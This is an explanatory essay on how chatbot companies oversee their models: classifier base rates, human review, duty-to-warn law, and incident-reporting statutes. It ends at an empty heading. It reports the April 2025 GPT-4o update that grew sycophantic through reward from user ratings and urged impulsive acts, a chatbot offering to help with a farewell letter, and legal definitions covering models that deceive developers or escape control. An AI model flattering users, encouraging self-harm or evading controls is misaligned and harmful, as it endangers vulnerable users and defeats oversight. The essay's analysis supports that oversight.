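On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Software that looks for dangerous users would have had nothing new to flag, because the users had not changed.

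*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's decision to launch a model update that turned out to be sycophantic. The update had done well on the company's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so they had no measurements to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the favorable test results and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong call.

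The A/B test results were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B tests then measured whether users liked the result, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on them.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI staff could see the problem. They rewrote the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could therefore withdraw the new version within days, but it had no rule that gave the testers' doubts any weight before the launch. It has since said that it will treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good, though it still decides whose doubts are serious enough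 to block one.

### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The nearest thing to a legal standard for this kind of oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be able to:

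- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices, and others are for uses the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The list does not include companionship or emotional support. The duties are also not yet in force, because an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

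General-purpose chatbots may still be classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that a company presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses in its terms, marketing and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service alone is not enough. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), which names ChatGPT as an example of a multi-purpose tool, says this effectively creates a presumption that such systems are high-risk, which companies are likely to find hard to rebut. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form.

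Oddly, Article 14 would then apply to ChatGPT because an employer might use it to screen job applicants, not because of the conversations that worry the families in these lawsuits.

Article 14 also fits a recruiter better than a chatbot company. A recruiter can reject a ranking of candidates before it affects anyone. ChatGPT's reply reaches the user within seconds, and only the user, who may be 15 and in despair, can disregard it. People at the company can act only before the model's release or after the reply. For them, overriding the output means rewriting the model's instructions or retraining it, and using the stop button means withdrawing a model or switching off a feature.

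When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 of the EU AI Act forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. This provision is narrow, but a chatbot company could easily adopt the same rule voluntarily before sending officers to somebody's home.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

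Adding a person to a process may not make it safer, because people tend to defer to automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct score about 80% of the time, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 45%.

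The effect is usually smaller than that. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

At a chatbot company, a classifier's score can influence how a human reviewer reads a conversation. A reviewer who sees "95% likely self-harm" above a conversation may read a song lyric as a confession. A low score does more damage, because the conversation may never reach a reviewer. According to Adam Raine's family, OpenAI's software gave his last photograph a self-harm score of 0%.

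Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that Article 14 does much about automation bias. It requires developers to make overseers aware of the bias, but awareness does not remove causes such as bad design or time pressure. It also puts that duty on the developer, while the bias appears at the organization that uses the system. And a regulator would struggle to prove that the bias had occurred, since for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. The developer and the organization using the system are less separate for consumer chatbots, since one company usually builds the model and the classifiers and decides who reviews the flags. Proving bias is at least as hard, because nobody can say for certain what a person whose account was closed would have done.

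In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before an institution relies on human oversight, it should have to produce evidence that people can perform it and let outsiders examine that evidence.

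Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to chatbot companies. The statement "Trained personnel review flagged conversations" can reassure people even if the personnel are bad at reviewing them. A company could test its reviewers fairly cheaply by giving them old conversations whose outcomes it knows, some with the correct score attached, some with a false one and some with none.

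### Six tests

Article 14 and this research suggest six things to ask about any company's oversight. Information and authority come fairly directly from Article 14. Competence comes from Article 26, which requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Time, independence and an outside check on the record are closer to what concerned Green and the experimenters.

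| Test | What would pass it at a chatbot company | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers see the chatbot's replies, and similar replies to other users | Reviewers read the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time |
| Competence | Reviewers are trained, and the company measures how often they are right | Training on its policies, and experts for difficult cases, but no accuracy figures |
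| Time | Enough minutes for each case, and a decision while it still matters | A target of under an hour for Trusted Contact alerts |
| Authority | Someone who finds a fault can get the model changed or withdrawn | It withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and says behavior problems can now block a launch |
| Independence | That person does not answer to the team whose product is at stake | Outside experts advise, but OpenAI decides |
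| Record | Outsiders can check decisions, including decisions to do nothing | A count of police referrals for one quarter |

OpenAI does best on authority, where it has shown that it can act, and worst on independence. Reading the table as a ranking of companies would be unfair, because OpenAI has said more about its process than its competitors have.

Hiring more people helps much less with rare events than one would expect, although it makes time look like the easiest test for a rich company to pass.

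### The arithmetic of rare events

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. A reviewer cares more about a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that turn out to be true cases. It depends on the detector and also on how common true cases are:

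positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for sensitivity and specificity from an audit of a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In a random sample of 600 conversations, software that looks for suicide and self-harm risk flagged all 6 true cases (a sensitivity of 100%) and correctly left 589 of the other 594 unflagged (a specificity of 99.16%). The table applies these two rates to a million conversations at three levels of prevalence.

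| How common true cases are | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in the Ash sample) | 10,000 | 8,316 | About 55% |
| 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning) | 1,500 | 8,387 | About 15% |
| One in a million (a guess at planned killings) | 1 | 8,400 | About 1 in 8,400 |

The number of people the detector is meant to find shrinks from row to row, but the detector is equally good in all three. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone is harmless in each case.

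This is only an illustration, because no company has published the figures needed for an estimate. With only six true cases, a detector that catches just 54% of such cases could have produced the same result. Specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%, so at 0.15% prevalence, between 7% and 33% of flags would be correct. OpenAI's 0.15% counts users in a week, whereas the Ash figures count conversations. People on a mental-health app often talk about distress, so the same software might raise fewer false alarms among ChatGPT users asking about homework and recipes.

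Suppose software with these error rates checked each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users for suicidal planning just once a week. It would flag almost 12 million people each week. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person and read for 35 hours a week, OpenAI would need about 28,000 of them.

If the rate of planned killings is one in a million, about 24,000 reviewers would check 10 million flags a week to find 1,200 true cases. Each reviewer would see one roughly every five months, after dismissing 8,400 false alarms.

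People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen bags. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Reading conversations is a different task, but a reviewer who correctly dismisses thousands of alerts in a row will presumably start dismissing them out of habit. Adding reviewers would not solve this problem, because each would still see mostly false alarms.

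Companies limit how many weak signals reach a person by raising the threshold, combining several signals, or having a more capable model read the flagged conversations first. These methods all reduce false alarms, but they also risk dropping some true cases before a human sees them. The alternative is to pay for more human reviewers. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* describes a California bill, AB 1988, that would make companion chatbots pause after repeated expressions of crisis and stay silent until a human moderator has reviewed the conversation, which reverses the usual default. The bill was in a state Senate committee in mid-2026. How well this works for someone in distress late at night would depend heavily on how many moderators are on duty.

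### What better classifiers change

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures for one detector that show how much improvement is possible. The detector, an image classifier that OpenAI offers free to vetted organizations, looks for child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. It complements hash-matching, which can find only images that somebody has already identified. OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right, as OpenAI also said.

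Early users of the classifier also reported results. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, so they are a poor basis for judging whether the tool works better at one company than the other.

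In the illustration, at 0.15% prevalence, the same 48% cut in flags would raise the share that are right from 15% to about 29%, and OpenAI would need some 13,000 fewer reviewers. At a prevalence of one in a million, the share would rise from 1 in 8,400 to about 1 in 4,400, which is still far too low to justify calling the police. For half of the flags to be right at that prevalence, the software could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in a million.

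An abusive image is itself the offense, so a trained reviewer can identify it by looking, but no reviewer can confirm from a conversation that its author will kill somebody. Developers can therefore train and test image classifiers on confirmed examples, as OpenAI did with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of such images. They have few confirmed examples of people who told a chatbot about a planned killing and then carried it out.

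A classifier that does well on average can also fail badly for one group. OpenAI published a model card for its classifier that detects child abuse images. A model card describes how developers trained and tested a model and where it falls short. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 85% to 90% for other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, that signal misses nearly four in ten images of abused Black children. The researchers credit OpenAI for publishing these results, since other developers have published nothing comparable and may do no better.

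ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner, so it had some reason to judge the classifier favorably. ROOST also notes OpenAI's explanation that precision (positive predictive value) can be very different on real traffic than on a test set. The base rate is an obvious reason, because abuse usually makes up a far larger share of a test set than of ordinary uploads.

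Organizations need such figures to decide where to set the threshold for a flag and how many reviewers to hire. OpenAI has published them for abuse images, but not for the classifiers meant to detect users who are suicidal or intend to kill someone.

### When to call the police

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, many people argued that companies should have to report threats they read. The argument has a precedent in psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, decided he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

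Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Many American states now require therapists to act on serious threats, while others only permit them to do so.

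The argument for extending a therapist's duty to warn to chatbot companies is that the company knows about the danger, the victim does not, and a phone call is a small burden compared with a life. A chatbot company knows more than a therapist in one respect, because it has months of the user's exact words. But it knows much less in others, because its reviewers have never met the user and cannot ask a follow-up question. They also cannot arrange a hospital bed. Courts have based the therapist's duty partly on a special relationship with the patient, and OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case.

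The Tarasoff case suggests that a referral to the police isn't always enough. Poddar's psychologist called the police, but nobody told Tarasoff, and that was the failure. OpenAI describes telling the police about threats to others, but it doesn't describe telling the person under threat.

The first argument against a low threshold is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and most of those who mention violence have done nothing wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the private nature of ChatGPT conversations.

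A loose rule could also produce many false alarms, as the arithmetic shows, and these can have serious consequences for the people wrongly flagged. The Brazilian father spent 54 days in custody without being charged. In the United States, a visit from armed officers can itself be fatal, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. About one in five of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database of police shootings.

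Finally, people who expect the chatbot company to report them may stop confiding in the chatbot. Justice William Clark argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hold back, leading to more violence. Some evidence supports him. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for, so one study does not settle the question. The argument is also weaker for chatbots than for therapists, because a chatbot is not a trained professional and may have been either calming the user or encouraging them toward violence.

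Much of the disagreement is about how much worse it is to miss a killing than to send the police to a harmless person. Suppose a company thinks it is 100 times as bad, and that a referral would stop the killing. It should then refer anyone whose chance of killing is above about 1 in 100. In the illustration, a flag by itself means a chance of 1 in 8,400. To justify a referral, the reviewer has to find something in the conversation that is about 84 times as common among real attackers as among the harmless people whom the software flags. A named victim, a date and a new gun might well be enough, but months of violent fantasies with no victim probably would not be. If the company thought a missed killing was 1,000 times as bad, it would need evidence only about eight times as common among attackers, and the fantasies might be enough.

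Nobody has the data to do this calculation properly, and a harm that falls on everyone, such as the loss of a place to confide, is hard to include. But the calculation helps explain why two reasonable people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether to call the police. The threshold for calling also depends on what the police do next, and it should be higher if officers often arrive too late or make things worse.

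Milder measures, such as ending a chat automatically, can have lower thresholds. OpenAI now responds in stages to ChatGPT users who look for child abuse material. It first interrupts the attempt with a warning about the consequences and directs the user to sources of help. It then removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

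### Unflagged chats, appeals and outside audits

A company that reads only flagged conversations can learn how many of its flags were wrong, but it can learn about cases its software missed only from the news. OpenAI says of its work against child exploitation that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". This protects the privacy of everyone else, but it also prevents reviewers from finding abuse that the classifier missed.

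The remedy is to read some unflagged conversations as well. In the Ash audit, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing whether the software had flagged them. But random sampling takes a lot of reading when cases are rare. At 0.15% prevalence, 600 conversations would contain about one true case. If the software caught 90% of cases, reviewers would have to read about 6,700 unflagged conversations to find a single miss, which would take more than 550 hours at five minutes each. A more efficient approach is to concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold, as Stamatis and colleagues also did, and to keep a smaller random sample for misses that scored far below it.

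Sampling means that strangers read the private conversations of people who gave no cause for concern. Companies can reduce the intrusion by removing names, asking for volunteers or having software read the sample first, but volunteers may not be typical, and the software may miss the same things as the software it is checking. Still, reading a few thousand conversations with the names removed seems a small intrusion for learning whether a detector that scans a billion people works. The same readers could also record how the chatbot behaved, so that the sample helps oversee the chatbot as well as the detector.

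Appeals reveal errors in the other direction. Users who think OpenAI banned them unfairly can appeal, and the share of bans the company then reverses is a rough measure of how often its reviewers are wrong. It is rough because many people will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing, and it means little if the original reviewer hears the appeal. A user suspended for 24 hours may regain access before anyone reads the appeal. Nobody appeals a company's decision to do nothing, so appeals could not have uncovered the mistake in Tumbler Ridge.

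Outside auditors could check all of this, and European law now requires independent audits for part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function now falls under duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. It is less clear how far those duties extend beyond search, so the audits may not cover a conversation in which a teenager confides in ChatGPT and it never looks anything up. The Act also has companies choose and pay their own auditors, which limits how independent the audits can be.

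An independent benchmark may be more useful than an audit for detectors, because it would test every company's software on the same cases. OpenAI's model card calls for such a benchmark for child abuse images, and ROOST has begun its own research into how accurate such tools are. A similar benchmark for suicide risk would need a shared set of real conversations, used with the consent of the people who wrote them.

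### The people who read

Meaningful oversight depends on people who spend their working days reading about suicide, abuse and murder. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Chatbot reviewers see fewer images and read more text, but they follow one person's decline at length, and some will learn that someone whose conversation they dismissed has died. Reviewers who are numb or exhausted make worse decisions, and if they leave after a few months, the review team loses their experience.

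Better classifiers reduce reviewers' exposure to traumatic material less than the workload figures suggest. Rodriguez and colleagues note that such software can shield investigators from high-volume exposure, which is true when it sorts material that people would otherwise have to view one item at a time. But a classifier that flags half as many images and finds the same number of abusive ones removes only harmless images from review, so reviewers see just as many abusive images, closer together. Companies that want to keep experienced reviewers will have to limit how many hours anyone spends on the worst material, blur images by default and pay for counseling, and they should count the time this takes when calculating how many reviewers they need.

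## What must chatbot companies report, and what do they publish by choice?

Every figure on OpenAI's police referrals comes from OpenAI, which chose what to count. Laws now require chatbot companies to report some things, but rarely what the families suing them want to know. A useful test of these laws is what they would require a company to report if an adult who had been confiding in a general assistant such as ChatGPT described a wish to die, the chatbot encouraged it, and the person died by suicide that night.

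As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the only law that would plausibly require the company to routinely report that death to a government, and the company could dispute that requirement. Several American states will collect a yearly count that might include the conversation, but only if the chatbot suggested a crisis line.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | To whom, and by when | Does the public see it? | The adult's suicide |
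|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 1, 2027 | Yes | Only as a crisis referral, if there was one |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbot companies | Yearly | Own website and apps, under a law effective in 2027 | Yes | Same |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Companion chatbot companies, defined more narrowly | Yearly | Own website, by December 31 | Yes | Same, if the law covers the chatbot |
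| Hawaii SB 3001 | Companion chatbot companies | Yearly | Health department, from January 1, 2028 | The reporting clause does not require it | Same |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Companies offering conversational AI to the public | Yearly | Attorney general, by July 1 under draft rules | Yes, the data | Same, plus general information on failures |
| California SB 1119 | Larger companion chatbot companies that admit children | Audit, first due by January 1, 2029 | Summary to the attorney general within 30 business days | A high-level summary | No |
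| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only in anonymized yearly totals | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | State office, within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Not the individual reports | No |
| US child abuse reporting law | Online service providers | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | National clearinghouse, as soon as reasonably possible | Only totals | No |
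| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | AI Office, without undue delay | No | Plausibly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National regulator, within 10 days of learning of a death | No | Not before December 2027 |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Discovery of illegal content | The authorities, with no fixed number of days | No | Possibly |
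| UK and Australian online safety laws | Companies the regulator chooses | A demand from the regulator | The regulator, by the date it sets | Sometimes | Only if the regulator asks |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Large chatbot companies | Digital safety plan | Digital Safety Commission | In part | Not in its count of police notifications |

### The yearly count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was the model for the American state laws. CalMatters' bill database (*SB 243*, 2025) has the final text and earlier drafts. From July 2027, each company must report how many crisis referrals its chatbot issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention then posts the data online.

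The report may contain only those items, so a company that wanted to disclose the total number of conversations from which the referrals came would have to publish it elsewhere.

The first draft would have required much more, with companies counting how often they detected suicidal thoughts in minors, how many of those minors attempted suicide, how many died, and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Lawmakers soon dropped the counts of attempts and deaths, which companies would seldom know about. In the final round of amendments, they deleted the count of how often chatbots raised the subject, along with a requirement for regular independent audits. In the same round, they added a duty to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, although the final law does not require companies to report how often they detect such thoughts.

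Other states copied the final version. Washington's law requires companies to publish their protocols and the previous year's number of referrals on their websites and apps, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The text from the Hawaii State Legislature requires a similar report to the health department and, like California's, allows it to contain only the required information. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to post the number of referrals for the previous calendar year by December 31. Companies could therefore publish the figure for 2027, the first full year under Oregon's law, as late as December 31, 2028.

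A reporting duty applies only if the law covers the chatbot. According to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do, while Oregon defines it by how it behaves. Oregon's definition includes asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. ChatGPT can sustain a relationship with a user, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT mostly answers questions and so falls outside Oregon's law.

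Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, but not all of them require a report. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, has no reporting requirement.

### Referrals and harmful outputs

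The crisis referrals counted under SB 243 are a chatbot's attempts to help, so the count leaves out harmful replies. A chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide without mentioning a crisis line would add nothing to the company's count, and one that gave a crisis line's number ten times but still encouraged the suicide could add ten. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. Under SB 243, those would presumably have counted as more than 100 referrals, while the offer to help write a farewell letter would not have appeared.

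The made-up figures below show how much the two kinds of count can differ. Each chatbot has a million conversations and makes at most one referral per conversation.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a suicidal user | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Referrals to suicidal users | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Referrals to other users | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Total referrals, as California counts them | 9,400 | 2,400 |
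| Share of referrals that went to suicidal users | 15% | 58% |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged suicide | 10 | 100 |

A's total is higher because its software is less precise, not because it has more troubled users or stronger safeguards, and B is ten times as likely to encourage a suicide. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell this. A rising total is equally hard to interpret, because it could come from more users, more distress, a more sensitive classifier or a chatbot that adds a hotline to every sad message.

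Colorado comes closest to fixing this. Its law lets the attorney general require any extra metrics needed to judge whether a company's safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed draft rules that would make companies report the total number of conversations, the number of referrals, and the share of referrals that went to people who actually showed a risk of suicide or self-harm (the positive predictive value). Companies would have to provide the underlying records within 30 days if the state asked for them. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation database, says the attorney general's office will post the report data publicly.

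Judged on accuracy alone, B would still look like the better chatbot. The draft does require companies to explain how they identify and measure failures of their protocols, and to report the values of any metrics they use. A company that already counts harmful replies would therefore have to disclose the number, but one that doesn't count them might not have to start.

The draft does require direct counts for sexual content. Companies would report how many times other people told them that a minor had received sexual material or had a sexually explicit interaction, how many of those reports proved true, and how many cases they found themselves. Oddly, the draft doesn't require the same figures for encouragement of suicide, though Colorado could add them. The attorney general revised the draft in October and had not issued final rules by the public hearing on October 26.

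Harmful replies are harder to count than referrals. Software can tally referrals because they are usually standard messages, but a person has to judge whether a reply like "I understand why you want it to stop" is kind or encourages suicide. A company could estimate the rate of harmful replies from a sample. If clinicians graded 1,000 randomly chosen conversations with suicidal users and found 10 harmful ones, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is precise enough to distinguish a chatbot that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time. Someone outside the company should draw the sample, because the easiest way for a company to report few harmful replies is to search for them less thoroughly.

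### Adam's Law

California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine. CalMatters (2026) lists it as enacted on September 10, 2026. Most of its safety duties begin in July 2027 and protect only users under 18, so it would not require a report about the adult in the example. If the person had been 17, the company would have more duties but still would not have to report the death to the state.

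A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records are valuable to families, who in several of the lawsuits learned what had happened from chat logs. But the state finds out only if the family complains, sues or persuades a prosecutor to look into the case.

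The law also requires companies that admit children to run a "public incident reporting mechanism", through which a third party, such as a teacher, can report a danger to the company. The company does not have to publish these reports or pass them on. Consumers will be able to complain directly to the attorney general through a separate channel, which the state must set up by January 1, 2028.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess how it could harm children and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The assessment must summarize test results for each kind of harm, describe the methods and, if the company relied only on public benchmarks, explain why it ran no tests of its own. An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 would probably qualify as a substantial modification, and excessive flattery is one of the behaviors that companies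 must try to prevent with children. OpenAI would then have had to assess the risk of flattery, which it had no evaluation for before launch. The company keeps the assessment, but auditors can see it.

Outside auditors must check each company's compliance by January 1, 2029, every two years after that, and before any major change that increases the risk to children. The law contains two versions of the audit section with the same deadlines, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. That probably includes Character.AI, whose characters are at the center of some of the best-known cases involving children.

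An auditor certifies the full audit report under penalty of perjury, but the company writes the summary that goes to the attorney general and attests to it without that penalty. The company also publishes a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can request the full report "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill would have required that every audit report go to the attorney general and that a public report on them be issued each year from 2028. Lawmakers removed both requirements, along with a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors.

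### Frontier laws and catastrophic incidents

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report individual incidents. Both apply to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, which the laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report.

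Those are quick deadlines, but the definition of an incident is narrow. SB 53 covers four kinds:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

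A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. One suicide is far below this threshold, and 60 suicides over a year would not meet it either, because they are separate incidents. A model is more naturally described as out of its developer's control when it acts on its own and cannot be stopped than when it writes a terrible reply, though a lawyer could perhaps argue that a chatbot urging somebody to die also qualifies.

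The federal child abuse reporting law has a much lower threshold. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material, even a single image, must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. The law does not require companies to search for such material, so a company that never looks may have nothing to report.

OpenAI sent the center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. The totals alone don't show whether the rise reflects more abuse, more users, more ways to upload images or better detection. They do show that a chatbot company can report individual cases on a large scale when the law defines them clearly, which is easier to do for illegal images than for harmful conversations.

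### Europe's two incident duties

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. Two of the Act's articles use this definition, and they apply to different companies at different times.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. A developer must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the article has little practical effect yet. If regulators then treat general assistants as high-risk,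 companies could also have to report a suicide that followed an entirely private conversation.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer can show that it doesn't pose such a risk. The article has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets a 10-day limit for reporting when a model is involved in a death.

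If the adult in the example lived in France, this duty would be the most likely to apply. It would apply only if the company knew about the death and thought it reasonably likely that the model had contributed to it. The company could argue that the person was already suicidal, as OpenAI has said of Adam Raine, but the words "directly or indirectly" count against that argument. It could also argue that Article 55 is about society-wide risks. That question is less settled, because Article 55 borrows a definition written for AI systems and applies it to the models inside them. A company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model might have no duty under Article 55, and the model's developer might never hear of the death.

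These reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether companies have filed any about suicides.

### China, Britain, Australia and Canada

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Whether this would cover a reply encouraging suicide depends on whether officials consider the reply illegal. The rules at least base reporting on what the chatbot wrote, which is a better trigger than how often it suggested a hotline. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also proposed rules for humanlike chatbots. The draft would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly talks of suicide, and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Intervening this way may help the user more in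 the moment than a report would.

Britain and Australia rely on regulators to request information from companies. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, can demand information from the services it regulates, including for a coroner investigating a child's death. The Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, but in February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but a company does not have to notify Ofcom each time its chatbot appears to encourage it.

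In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner used similar powers to order four companion chatbot companies, including the one behind Character.AI, to explain how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The US Federal Trade Commission had sent comparable orders to seven companies the month before. A regulator can get better answers by asking its own questions than by using a standard form, but it has to suspect a problem first.

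Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to count police notifications only when the threat is to other people, which excludes suicides.

### System cards and safety reports

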